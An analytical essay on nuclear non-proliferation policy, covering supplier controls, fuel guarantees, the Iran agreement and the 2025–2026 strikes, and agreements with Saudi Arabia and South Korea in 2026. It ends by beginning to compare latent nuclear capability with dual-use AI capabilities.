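Wohlstetter objected that safeguards are designed to detect missing material, while a state can legally build up a stock of plutonium with none missing. He proposed changing export agreements so that "accumulating readily fissionable material becomes a violation, whether accounted for or not". Other governments could then object as soon as the stock appeared, without showing that the state had diverted anything or wanted a bomb.

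He combined this rule with an offer. The United States would sell low-enriched uranium at the same prices to any state without nuclear weapons that put all its nuclear facilities under safeguards and agreed not to acquire enrichment plants, reprocessing plants, nuclear explosives or material it could quickly convert into them. It would lease the fuel or otherwise arrange for its return after use, so that its plutonium did not pile up abroad. It would also put off separating plutonium at home for at least five or ten years.

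Wohlstetter was willing to consider multinational enrichment plants if they shipped only low-enriched uranium. He opposed multinational centres that would ship plutonium fuel, because customers could easily extract the plutonium.

He argued that the restrictions would cost little. He calculated that even free reprocessing would change the price of nuclear electricity by only 1 or 2 per cent, and reprocessing was in fact expensive. A reprocessing plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, was originally estimated at about $50 million, had already cost $250 million, and might cost about $1 billion in total.

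Japan's unused plutonium suggests that he was right about reprocessing. His economic case is weaker for enrichment, because most power reactors need enriched fuel, although that does not mean every country with a reactor needs its own enrichment plant.

### Supplier controls after India's test

India's 1974 explosion showed that a state could use civilian imports to make a nuclear device. According to Wohlstetter, the United States at first played this down, denying that India had violated anything except a Canadian interpretation of the supply agreement and trying hard to hide India's use of American heavy water.

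By 1976 the United States was pressing other exporters, in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, not to sell enrichment or reprocessing plants even under safeguards. It blocked French sales of reprocessing plants to South Korea and Taiwan, but failed to stop West Germany from agreeing to sell both kinds of plant to Brazil, or France from agreeing to sell a reprocessing plant to Pakistan. The American position was inconsistent, because by Wohlstetter's estimate the United States had itself shipped about five tons of highly enriched uranium abroad, perhaps enough for 300 bombs.

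American policy then became stricter. In 1977 President Carter indefinitely deferred commercial reprocessing in the United States, partly to set an example for other countries. A 1978 law required most countries that bought American reactors or fuel to accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities. That year the suppliers published guidelines calling for restraint in exporting sensitive plants, and France backed out of its sale to Pakistan. Sokolski notes that the United States and most other suppliers cut India off from most of the civilian nuclear goods they controlled.

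Refusing to sell enrichment and reprocessing plants worked better than setting an example by forgoing commercial reprocessing. Few countries have since been able to buy a complete plant of either kind, but Britain, France and Japan carried on reprocessing after Carter's decision. They had already invested in plutonium and did not share the American view that they could do without it.

### Fuel guarantees

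A country may say it needs an enrichment plant because foreign suppliers could cut off its fuel. A guaranteed supply is meant to address this worry. It also makes the country's motives easier to judge, because energy security is a less convincing explanation if the government turns down cheap, reliable fuel and builds a small, expensive plant.

In 2004 President George W. Bush offered states assured access to nuclear fuel if they had not yet developed the ability to make it and agreed not to. According to Sokolski, the states that refused to give up what they saw as their right to make fuel included Australia, Canada, South Africa, Jordan, Iran and Argentina. Several were close American partners with no apparent interest in a bomb, so refusal alone is weak evidence of a state's intentions.

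The IAEA later set up a reserve in Kazakhstan that holds about enough low-enriched uranium for one large power reactor. A member state can apply to buy from it if its normal supply fails for reasons that are neither commercial nor technical. The state does not have to renounce enrichment. This made the reserve easier for governments to accept, but it also means the reserve does nothing directly to limit the number of enrichment plants.

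No fuel guarantee is completely reliable, because the countries that provide it can change their minds. Iranian officials have often cited their country's stake in Eurodif, an enrichment company based in France that never delivered enriched uranium to Iran. Russia later supplied fuel for Iran's power reactor and agreed to take it back after use, yet Iran went on enriching. Guaranteed fuel can be enough for a government that mainly wants electricity, but it is much less useful to one that wants independence, prestige or the option of a weapon.

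### Agreements to renounce enrichment and reprocessing

The United States can also require countries to give up enrichment and reprocessing as a condition of nuclear trade. Under Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, it must have a formal agreement, known as a 123 agreement, with a country before exporting significant nuclear material or equipment there. The United Arab Emirates gave up both activities in its 2009 agreement. The Cato Institute's *Three Problems with the US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* describes these terms as the "gold standard".

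The Emirates went on to build a large nuclear power station that runs on imported fuel, so a country can have nuclear electricity without the enrichment or reprocessing plants that would bring it close to a bomb. But the Emirates had already adopted a policy of forgoing those plants before it signed its agreement with the United States. Its example does not show that the United States could get the same promise from a government that wants to keep the option of building them.

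The Emirates' promise also depends on the terms their neighbours get. In a side understanding to the 2009 agreement, the United States said that no other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East would receive more favourable terms. If one did, the Emirates could ask to renegotiate, which could undo the limit they had accepted.

### The 2015 agreement with Iran

The 2015 agreement between Iran and six world powers let Iran continue enriching uranium within limits. Iran could use 5,060 of its oldest centrifuges, enrich to no more than 3.67 per cent, and keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium gas. That much gas contains about 203 kg of uranium, roughly a quarter of the amount needed at that enrichment level to produce one significant quantity. Starting from that stock, with each centrifuge providing about 0.9 separative work units a year, breakout would take about a year. Iran also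 agreed to redesign a reactor so that it would produce much less plutonium and, for 15 years, not to reprocess spent fuel.

Iran promised never to seek nuclear weapons, but the other governments did not have to believe it, because they would have had the same year's warning at declared plants even if Iran was lying. The agreement still took effect in January 2016, a month after the IAEA concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003.

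The agreement's limits were temporary, and most of those on centrifuges and enrichment were due to end after 10 to 15 years. Critics said that this only postponed the problem, while supporters could reply that a government's aims might change in that time. The agreement broke down before either view could be tested. The United States withdrew in 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was complying with the nuclear limits, and Iran began to exceed them the following year.

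Iran's breakout time then fell from about a year to weeks, because the country still had centrifuges, factories and trained staff. If the agreement had ended enrichment altogether, Iran would have needed longer to recover its position, but it had refused such a ban, so the negotiators accepted a less lasting limit.

### Giving up nuclear power

The 1980 *Foreign Affairs* article *Nuclear Power and Nuclear Bombs*, by Amory Lovins, Hunter Lovins and Leonard Ross, took the argument furthest by proposing to phase out nuclear power altogether. Without a civilian nuclear industry, they argued, the ingredients of a bomb would no longer be ordinary items of trade. A government would find them harder to buy and would have no innocent explanation if caught trying.

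They thought the world would lose little by giving up nuclear power, because it was already failing commercially. They also thought it could do little to replace oil, since countries burned only a small part of their oil to generate electricity, and that efficiency and renewable energy would be cheaper. They wanted the nuclear-armed states to reduce their own arsenals too, and treated this as part of the same problem.

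Ending nuclear power would remove the civilian cover for weapons work and make that work easier to recognise. But it would remove a restraint that Miller identified, because countries that depend on imported fuel have more to lose from sanctions. Banning enrichment and reprocessing in more countries would preserve that dependence. A ban that covered only power stations would also miss research reactors, the type of plant that produced India's first bomb material.

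Governments now show little interest in a phase-out. The United States aims to quadruple its nuclear capacity to 400 gigawatts by 2050, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. sees scope for nuclear fuel-cycle cooperation with Korea*.

### Whether the treaty protects fuel plants

The "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy in Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is usually read as covering enrichment and reprocessing, as long as the work has a civilian use and is open to inspection. When Sokolski wrote in 2010, governments as different as those of Iran, Japan, Germany, Brazil and the United States held this view.

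Sokolski disagrees, pointing out that the treaty protects the right only "in conformity with" Articles I and II, which ban spreading or making weapons. He argues that this also implies conformity with Article III, on safeguards. He doubts that the treaty protects a plant as peaceful if inspectors cannot detect a diversion in time to stop a bomb, because such a plant is not properly safeguarded. He adds that the treaty's promise to share the benefits of nuclear energy should not cover plants that are both dangerous and unprofitable.

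His precedent is Article V, which promised to share the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions. No state ever applied for them, because cleaning up the radioactive debris would have cost more than using ordinary explosives. Governments came to treat any nuclear test as unacceptable, although the text had not changed. So the treaty's meaning can shift, which matters because amending it is nearly impossible.

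But Article V lapsed because nobody wanted what it offered. Many countries do want enriched uranium, and some have run fuel plants under safeguards for decades without other members treating them as treaty violations. Poorer states can also point to the treaty's preamble, which says that even technological by-products of work on nuclear explosives should be available for peaceful purposes. Sokolski argues well for changing the rule, but less convincingly that it already has the meaning he wants.

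A second dispute concerns the word "manufacture", which the treaty does not define. In 1968 William Foster, who led the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told the Senate that the purpose of an activity would help show whether it broke Article II. He said that building a prototype device would count as manufacture, as would making components usable only in a nuclear explosive. Enriching uranium or stockpiling fissile material for a peaceful programme under safeguards would not. This was an American interpretation and did not bind other members.

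Under Foster's test, a state that came close to a bomb through civilian work alone would have acted lawfully, because it had no forbidden purpose. A threshold state that had also made weapon components would probably have broken the treaty, even if it never assembled them. A hedging state that has the material but has only studied weapon designs is a harder case. It could say that it wanted only the option of a bomb, and it is unclear whether the treaty forbids that purpose.

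### Discrimination

Nearly all these limits let some countries keep plants that others may not build. The treaty already separates states with nuclear weapons from states without them. Bush's offer would also have divided the states without nuclear weapons, because those that had already developed fuel-making could continue.

A defender can reply that a rule may affect countries differently and still be fair if its reason applies to all of them. Wohlstetter tried to answer the objection by offering every customer the same fuel prices and asking the United States to hold back on plutonium at home. But his rule would have left American enrichment plants running and made other countries depend on them. The 1946 plan was fairer because no country would have owned such plants. A modern version would require countries including Japan, Germany and the United States to hand their plants over to an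 international body, which is one reason it is unlikely.

Another possible reply is that a new enrichment plant adds more danger than an existing one, because it gives another country the ability to make bomb material. That explains why a government might restrict new plants first, but not why a country should accept a permanent disadvantage for having started late.

### Whether limits drive the work into secrecy

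A government that cannot buy a safeguarded plant may build a secret one, which would leave inspectors with less information than before. After France backed out of the reprocessing deal, Pakistan produced material for its first bombs in centrifuges based on designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands. But the centrifuge project had begun before France withdrew, so the refusal cannot have started it. Supplying a country's civilian programme does not guarantee that it will work in the open, either. Brazil's armed forces ran a secret programme while the country was buying safeguarded plants from West Germany.

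Limits also make secret work easier to interpret. If a state has renounced enrichment, discovering a plant there is strong evidence that it has broken its commitment, whereas the plant might be civilian if enrichment were legal and common. The main risk is that nobody finds the plant, so limits on supply are less effective unless governments also search hard for undeclared work.

Limits on enrichment, reprocessing and supply are most likely to work against latent proliferation, in which a government drifts toward a weapon without deciding to build one. The undecided governments that worried Roberta Wohlstetter would not evade the limits by working in secret, as a determined government may well do.

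### Saudi Arabia in late 2026

On 22 July 2026, the United States and Saudi Arabia signed a 30-year nuclear cooperation agreement that does not follow the Emirati model. Saudi Arabia refused to give up enrichment or adopt the Additional Protocol, according to Ynet's *US intelligence warns Saudi Arabia has not ruled out nuclear weapons*. The two countries will spend two years studying whether enrichment on Saudi soil makes sense. If they decide it does, US companies and their suppliers would build and control a plant that could enrich uranium to 5 per cent at first and perhaps later to 20 per cent, without sharing the technology.

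President Trump has said that the agreement does not allow enrichment. That is true for now, but the agreement sets out how the United States and Saudi Arabia could approve it later. Enriching uranium to 20 per cent takes about nine-tenths of the enrichment work needed for a bomb. American control of an enrichment plant would be a safeguard, because it would keep Saudi engineers from learning how the machines work. But the plant would be on Saudi territory, and a future government might seize it.

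American intelligence agencies believe that Saudi Arabia has not ruled out nuclear weapons, but they have not concluded that it has decided to build them, according to a *Washington Post* report relayed in World Israel News' *US intel warns Saudis haven't ruled out nuclear weapons* (2026). Each step ahead has a civilian purpose, so other governments may never have an obvious moment to object. Two Democratic senators, Jeff Merkley and Ed Markey, have tried to create one by seeking a written commitment that the administration will not transfer enrichment technology after the study without another review and vote in Congress. The administration had not agreed, according to Jewish Insider's *Merkley, Markey move to force vote on Saudi nuclear deal* (2026).

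The Times of Israel's *Trump’s Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces US Senate vote amid Republican concerns* reports Secretary of State Marco Rubio's argument that the agreement keeps Saudi Arabia from building its programme with China or Russia. It also reports that Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, considers the inspection terms satisfactory even without the Additional Protocol.

American officials made Rubio's argument in 1976, when they said that the United States could influence its customers only by continuing to supply them. Wohlstetter replied that on this view "we can retain our leverage only if we never use it". He was right that influence is useless if a supplier never sets conditions. But the United States had fewer competitors then, and customers are harder to pressure when they can buy elsewhere.

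In early December, senators expected to vote within days on a resolution to block the agreement, though it had little chance of passing both houses before the review period ended mid-month. The two governments would then have to exchange letters to bring the agreement into force. Trump has said he will not complete it unless Saudi Arabia normalises relations with Israel, a condition that is not in the text.

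### South Korea in late 2026

South Korea needs American consent to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel covered by its 123 agreement, and it wants more freedom to do both. In November 2025 the United States said it supported a process leading to civilian enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, and it approved the country's plan to build nuclear-powered submarines. Almost a year later, Korea JoongAng Daily quoted an unnamed American official who saw opportunities to cooperate on enrichment and reprocessing but said there were still "a lot of issues" to work through.

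Progress on the submarines has also been slow. In September 2026 South Korea told the IAEA it wanted to discuss the special arrangement it would need to take submarine fuel out of normal safeguards. By the end of October, wider security talks with the United States were on hold with no second round scheduled, according to The Korea Times' *Time to turn ROK-US agreement into action* (2026). South Korea therefore has political support for fuel plants but still needs consent for the work.

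The Saudi agreement has strengthened the South Korean case. The Korea Times' July editorial *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026) argued that American willingness to allow enrichment in Saudi Arabia had exposed an inconsistency. Markey expects Iran, the Emirates, Egypt and Turkey to demand the same terms also.

### Favouring friends

The Nuclear Suppliers Group began as a response to India's test, but in 2005 the United States started negotiating civilian nuclear cooperation with India, which had by then tested several weapons. Sokolski reports that Pakistan, Israel and North Korea asked for similar treatment.

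For *Friendly Proliferation*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Chevreuil (2026) interviewed 42 experts at American think tanks and universities about whether the United States might let allies acquire nuclear capabilities. Thirty-three thought American limits on sensitive technology were becoming selective and negotiable. Twenty-three said the traditional policy of denying allies enrichment and reprocessing was disappearing, and 11 warned of a double standard that could provoke a rebellion among non-aligned states. At least five saw a tiered policy, in which the United States relaxes its limits for some partners but keeps them for Taiwan, Ukraine and the Baltic states, where a move towards a bomb could lead to rapid escalation.

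These are the opinions of a small group of experts, so they are better evidence of how people in Washington see the policy than of the policy itself. Thirty of the 42 also thought the United States was unlikely to formally accept its allies having nuclear weapons. But the United States signed the Saudi agreement after the interviews, and that agreement fits the trend most of the experts described.

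One can defend treating countries differently on the grounds that their governments differ, as Ford does in comparing Germany with Iran. An ally under American protection also has less need of a bomb, and the United States can threaten to withdraw that protection.

Yet a supplier that relaxes its limits for a friendly country is relying on that country's future governments as well as the present one, because a plant may last much longer than good relations do. In 1976 Iran was an American partner, and Wohlstetter noted that its shah planned to have 10,000 nuclear specialists trained. Three years later a revolution overthrew him and brought a hostile government to power.

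## Force against Iran's programme in 2025 and 2026

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear plants in June 2025 and went to war with Iran again in February 2026. American intelligence agencies had not said publicly before either attack that Iran's leaders had decided to build a bomb. Supporters of the attacks argued that it would be too late to act once such a decision came to light. Attacking a state because of its capability goes much further than inspecting it or limiting exports to it, because a mistaken attack kills people and nobody can undo it.

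### The evidence before June 2025

The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) estimates that on 13 June 2025, when Israel began its attack, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. That was 32.3 kg more than in the previous quarterly report. Iran also had about 8,600 kg enriched to lower levels, nearly all of it to 5 per cent or less.

The 60 per cent material contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, later told AP that the material could yield up to ten bombs if Iran chose to make them, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. He added that this did not mean Iran had a bomb.

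On 9 June, Grossi told the IAEA board that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three sites. The agency could not tell whether the material was still outside safeguards. Three days later the board found Iran in breach of its obligations.

Inspectors were still visiting the declared enrichment plants, and were at Fordow, the most heavily protected, on 10 June. But Iran had stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 and had removed many of the agency's cameras in June 2022, so the agency had lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making. It could measure the uranium at declared plants but could not rule out a hidden plant with centrifuges it had never counted.

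### What American and Israeli officials claimed

Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, told senators on 25 March 2025 that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not authorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. According to Jewish Insider's *Gabbard* (2025), she added that open discussion of nuclear weapons had increased inside the regime. Tollast (2025), in *US intelligence says Iran not building nuclear bomb*, quotes the written assessment that pressure on Khamenei had probably built up.

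By contrast, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said when he announced the attack on 13 June that Iran had enough highly enriched uranium for nine bombs. He said Iran had recently taken unprecedented steps to turn that uranium into weapons and could have a bomb within a year or even a few months. Israel did not publish independently verifiable evidence of those steps.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Gabbard was describing what Khamenei had authorised and Netanyahu was describing technical work. Scientists can do some weapons research without an order to build a bomb, as they did in India. FDD (2025), a Washington institute that favours a hard line on Iran, pointed out that the American assessment of 2024 had said Iran's recent work left it better placed to make a nuclear device if it ever wanted one. If Netanyahu was right about the work, Iran's critical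 time was shrinking, but that alone would not show that its leaders had chosen to build a weapon.

Before the June attack, American intelligence agencies thought Iran could produce the material for a bomb and build one in about three to six months, according to a Reuters report relayed in Mediafax's *Serviciile de informații SUA*.

### The argument for striking first

The case for force starts from that estimate. If it was right, other governments would have had only a few months to discover an Iranian decision to build a bomb and stop the work. Iran's past weapons programme, its uranium enriched to 60 per cent and its hostility to Israel gave them reason to worry.

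But force is also faster than sanctions and negotiations, which can take years. An air force that has prepared its plans can attack within days. With inspectors regularly at the plants, other governments could have expected to learn within weeks if Iran removed its uranium enriched to 60 per cent. A credible threat to bomb if that happened would have made it safer to wait.

Supporters of an early strike can answer that if Iran moved its uranium and some centrifuges into tunnels too deep for any bomb, other governments might discover the move at once and still have no way to respond militarily. This argument is better than one based only on the short critical time, because it explains why waiting might remove the option of acting later.

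On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA that it intended to set up a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, where it also had a tunnel complex. The plant may have been a sign that the opportunity to strike was closing. But Iran had declared the plant and offered to show it to inspectors, and the agency planned to inspect it the next day but cancelled when Israel attacked. A delay of even a day or two could have given other governments better information about the plant.

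The argument also depends on a judgement about Iran's government. Japan is probably within months of a bomb too, and a future Japanese government could hide a decision to build one, yet nobody proposes bombing its reprocessing plant. Anyone who supports striking Iran but not Japan is relying on evidence about what each government wants. That evidence may well justify treating them differently, but the case for force then depends on intentions as well as capability, so mistakes about intentions matter again.

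### What the June 2025 strikes achieved

The attacks, which the United States joined, lasted from 13 to 24 June. They hit all three working enrichment plants, which had contained more than 20,000 centrifuges. The IAEA judged from satellite images that the underground halls at Natanz were extensively damaged and that the damage at Fordow was probably very significant. The attacks also damaged workshops that made centrifuge parts and an area at Isfahan for producing uranium metal.

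On the first day, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote to Grossi that Iran would take "special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials". Grossi replied that Iran had to declare any transfer of material from a safeguarded plant. Inspectors have since been unable to check whether Iran moved any of its uranium.

President Trump said the strikes had obliterated the programme. American intelligence agencies estimated that Iran would need nine months to a year to build a bomb, according to Mediafax's account of the Reuters report. By those estimates, the strikes delayed a bomb by roughly six months. That delay mattered to governments that feared a bomb within months, but it was much less than Trump's claim implied.

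### The war of 2026

The evidence for a second attack was weaker. Early in 2026, the *New York Times* reported that American and Israeli intelligence saw no immediate nuclear threat. According to TRT World's *Trump weighs Iran strike despite intel saying no imminent nuclear threat*, the agencies had found little evidence that Iran had resumed high-level enrichment or taken concrete steps towards a warhead. They believed much of the enriched uranium was buried and out of reach.

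On 28 February, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and an Israeli air strike killed Khamenei that day. A White House statement on 1 March, which Zeale quotes, described a campaign to remove "the imminent nuclear threat posed by the Iranian regime". Trump said Iran had been weeks from a bomb.

Less than three weeks later, Gabbard wrote in testimony to the Senate that Iran had made no effort since June 2025 to rebuild its enrichment capability. The Straits Times' *Iran was not rebuilding nuclear enrichment, US intelligence finds* reports that she left this finding out when she spoke at the hearing and, when a senator asked about it, said she had been short of time. One of her senior aides, Joseph Kent, had resigned the day before, saying Iran posed no imminent threat.

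The administration had some evidence that Iran was negotiating in bad faith. Iran had been talking with American envoys in the days before the attack, and CIA director John Ratcliffe said that it "had no intentions of following through", according to NDTV's *'Iran Wasn't Restarting Nuclear Program'*. Even if he was right, his statement does not show that Iran was weeks from a weapon, because a government can also negotiate in bad faith to keep the option of building one, to gain time or to have sanctions lifted.

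Most of the strikes hit conventional military targets, but Israel also attacked several important nuclear sites. After two months of war, American agencies had not changed their estimate of nine to twelve months. The Reuters report suggested that a significant further delay might require destroying or removing the highly enriched uranium.

The intense fighting ended with a truce on 7 April. According to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026), a memorandum of understanding in June ended the war, but American strikes and Iranian attacks continued in July, and the two sides were still exchanging fire in November. The war killed thousands of people in Iran, and Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz blocked about a fifth of the world's oil supply.

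### Whether the threat was imminent

The UN Charter bans the use of force between states unless the Security Council authorises it or a state is acting in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments and lawyers accept that a state may also act just before an attack. The traditional standard for this comes from a nineteenth-century dispute between the United States and Britain over the steamer *Caroline*. The need for self-defence must be "instant" and "overwhelming" and leave no time for deliberation.

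On this standard, neither attack was lawful as a response to a nuclear threat. Before Iran could attack with a nuclear weapon, its leaders would have had to decide to build one, its engineers to finish it and fit it to a missile, and its leaders then to decide to use it. The American estimate of three to six months covered only the time needed to build the weapon. The White House phrase "imminent nuclear threat" blurs the difference between being close to having a weapon and being about to use one.

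Some lawyers prefer a broader standard that allows a state to act at its last effective opportunity, even if the attack it fears is some way off. This fits nuclear weapons better, since a defender might not survive waiting for a missile launch. The state still needs evidence that the other side means to attack and that it will have no later chance to stop the attack. In June 2025 Israel could at least point to the new plant at Isfahan. In February 2026 the last-chance argument was harder to make, because Iran had no known working enrichment plant and would have needed longer to build a bomb than before the first strikes.

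Israel can also argue that it did not need to show a new imminent threat because it was already in an armed conflict with Iran, which had fired missiles at it in April and October 2024. But Israel struck in June 2025, eight months after the last of those exchanges. Even within a continuing conflict, an attack in self-defence must be necessary and proportionate, and destroying enrichment plants would do little to stop conventional missiles.

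The broader standard has had little support in earlier cases. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Resolutions by the IAEA's member states also treat attacks on nuclear plants "devoted to peaceful purposes" as violations of international law, though it is disputable whether Iran's plants met that description.

### The loss of inspection

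The attacks also ended most on-site inspection in Iran. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July 2025 Iran adopted a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Grossi and Araghchi reached an agreement in Cairo that September, and inspectors returned to a few undamaged sites, including the Tehran research reactor. European governments had triggered the return of UN sanctions, and when these came back into force later that month, Iran stopped carrying out the agreement. Since February 2026, inspectors have worked only at the Bushehr power station.

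| | Early June 2025 | Early February 2026 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American estimate of time to a bomb | 3 to 6 months | 9 to 12 months | 9 to 12 months, as of May |
| Declared enrichment plants | Over 20,000 centrifuges | No known rebuilding | No sign of rebuilding |
| Inspectors' access | Regular visits to declared plants | A few undamaged sites the previous autumn | Bushehr only |
| Uranium at 60 per cent | 440.9 kg, under regular inspection | Unverified, probably buried | Unverified, location unknown |

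On 9 September 2026, the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes Council action as unlikely because Russia and China can veto it. Both countries also voted against discussing the matter when the Council met on 27 October, according to News' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026).

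Grossi told the Council that remote monitoring had found no sign of Iran repairing or rebuilding the damaged plants, as Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites* reports. He added that nothing could replace a visit. In its report of 13 November, the IAEA said it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared nuclear material. The agency did not find that Iran had diverted any, but it could not rule this out because it had not seen the uranium for 17 months. It usually aims to detect the loss of such material within one month.

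Iran argues that it does not have to accept full inspections while the United States threatens to attack it, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that no state can suspend its safeguards agreement by itself. They have the better legal case, since Iran remains a member of the treaty. Iran also has a practical worry, because inspectors at the bombed sites would learn what had survived, and an attacker could use that information. Both attacks came after critical findings by the IAEA. Even if the agency is not responsible for them, other governments may conclude that admitting inspectors can help an enemy choose its targets.

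The attacks therefore lengthened Iran's critical time by about six months, but made a decision to build a bomb harder to discover. By American estimates, if Iran had secretly begun building one in the autumn of 2025, it could have finished by the autumn of 2026. The United States and Israel may be able to detect such an effort without inspectors, and their intelligence on Iran's leadership was good enough for them to find and kill Khamenei. But other governments now have to rely on what the two countries tell them, and in 2026 the White House and its own intelligence agencies disagreed.

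### Whether an attack makes a bomb more likely

An attack destroys equipment, but it can also persuade a government that it needs a nuclear weapon. Suppose, for illustration, Iran had a 10 per cent chance each year of deciding to build a bomb and needed four months to build it. The chance of a bomb within two years would be about 16 per cent. If an attack raised the time needed to ten months and changed nothing else, that chance would fall to about 12 per cent. But if the attack also raised the yearly chance of a decision to 14 per cent, the chance of a bomb within two years would return to about 16 per cent.

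Over a single year, the yearly chance would have to rise to about 34 per cent to cancel the delay. These numbers are invented and don't account for possible further strikes. They suggest that force works best when another change is likely soon, such as a new agreement or government. The 2025 strikes did not lead to an agreement. In July 2026, American analysts thought continued military action was unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026).

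Earlier attacks on nuclear programmes had mixed results. After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq put more effort into secret enrichment and later came closer to a bomb than the CIA realised. Syria is not known to have rebuilt the suspected reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. Iraq had a larger scientific workforce than Syria and a leader who badly wanted a weapon. In these respects it may be a better guide to Iran, which has many trained specialists, though two cases are too few to be sure.

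Iranian politicians have talked more openly about leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, reports a senior member of parliament questioning the treaty's relevance after the attacks. The head of parliament's national security committee said in late November that members had already drafted withdrawal bills and could pass one quickly once the state decided, according to TASS's *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*. Such statements may be a bargaining tactic. Leaving would also give other governments a clear warning, which a state planning a secret bomb would want to avoid.

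### The threshold as a deterrent

Iran's ability to build a bomb did not prevent the attacks of June 2025 and February 2026, and probably helped to provoke the first. A threat to build a weapon after an attack deters only if the attackers expect the state to have enough material and time left to do it. Israel and the United States evidently thought they could destroy or delay the programme before Iran could carry out such a threat. The June 2025 strikes gave Iran the motive it had warned about, yet American agencies saw no rush to build a weapon. That may have made the threat less believable by the time of the second attack.

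Uncertainty about the missing uranium did not protect Iran either. The attackers seem to have been confident that Iran had no weapon yet, and Trump used the supposed nuclear danger as a reason to attack.

Iran also put pressure on the United States by closing the Strait of Hormuz, which raised costs for American consumers. Vice-President Vance blamed the war for his party's losses in the November elections. The closure has probably done more to limit further American attacks than Iran's nuclear programme has.

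Other governments could draw different lessons from this. A government that fears attack might decide to build a bomb quickly and in secret, because stopping just short of one leaves it exposed. Another might stay further from having one, so that nobody has a reason to attack its plants. The choice probably depends on whether the government thinks its enemies would leave it alone if it had no nuclear programme. Iranian officials have less reason to think so after the United States and Israel killed Iran's supreme leader and called for the overthrow of its government.

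### What nobody outside Iran knows in December 2026

Grossi said in June that the "widespread impression" was that the uranium was still near Isfahan, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. The November report described regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to the tunnels there, where Iran probably keeps its uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. The Arms Control Association thinks the agency is worried that Iran may be moving some of this uranium to the new enrichment plant in the same complex. Satellite images cannot show what the vehicles are carrying. The agency also does not know whether that plant contains working centrifuges or whether the strikes damaged it.

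Whether Iran can reach the uranium strongly affects any estimate of how close it is to a bomb, because a small hidden plant could finish the enrichment. The American estimate of nine to twelve months may be too short if the uranium is inaccessible, or too long if Iran has recovered it and has centrifuges ready, depending in the latter case on how much of the weapon design its scientists have completed.

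Iran's intentions are at least as uncertain. The judgement of March 2025 depended heavily on what Ali Khamenei had authorised. He is now dead, and there is no public American assessment of whether his son and successor, Mojtaba, takes the same view. Iran still denies wanting a weapon. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, Iran's deputy foreign minister has said that inspectors will not see the damaged plants until the war ends permanently, and that the request to visit them is probably meant to measure how well American weapons worked. These statements do not show whether Iran is hiding a bomb programme, because a government without one might say the same if it expected another attack.

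The talks that might have brought inspectors back have stalled. In late November, Trump suggested that he would give Iran until the new year to agree to a peace deal, according to CBS News' *Iran War Updates*. Sky News Arabia reported that he also said the United States would certainly target Pickaxe Mountain, an underground site near Natanz, if it acted again, although he said there had been no real activity there. On 1 December, while Netanyahu was pressing him for further military action, Trump said that the United States was no longer looking for an agreement "in any way, shape, or form", according to Xinhua's *Trump says U.S. no longer seeking agreement with Iran* (2026).

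## Applying the argument to artificial intelligence

Some debates about artificial intelligence (AI) also include the idea that others should respond to a capability before anyone decides to use it. A company may train an AI model to write and check software, and the model may also be able to break into other people's computers. If nobody set out to make a tool for attack, this resembles latent proliferation. Whether nuclear remedies such as inspection would suit AI depends partly on how similar the two technologies are.

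### Two dimensions of dual-use technology

In 2023 the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe published a theory of why governments can agree to limit some technologies and not others. Almost every technology has both civilian and military uses, so the label "dual-use" explains little by itself. Vaynman and Volpe ask how easily outsiders can tell military use from civilian use ("distinguishability") and how widely the economy and the armed forces use the technology ("integration").

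Distinguishability depends on what the equipment looks like, whether civilian and military versions come from the same production process, where their owners deploy them, and how quickly someone could convert one into the other. When distinguishability is low, other governments have to inspect closely to catch cheating. Integration determines how much those inspections could harm the inspected country. An inspector checking a factory for one banned type of military drone might also learn how the country makes all its other drones. When a technology is hard to distinguish and widely integrated, governments need intrusive inspections but will not accept them. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone". Of the 24 weapons technologies they studied, five fell into it, and only one of those, biotechnology, produced an agreement.

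Civilian nuclear fuel plants are hard to distinguish from military ones, because the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb. But these plants have few links to the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so an inspector who visits one learns little about a country's tanks or submarines. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors to steal nuclear trade secrets, but they raised no wider military risk. They also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

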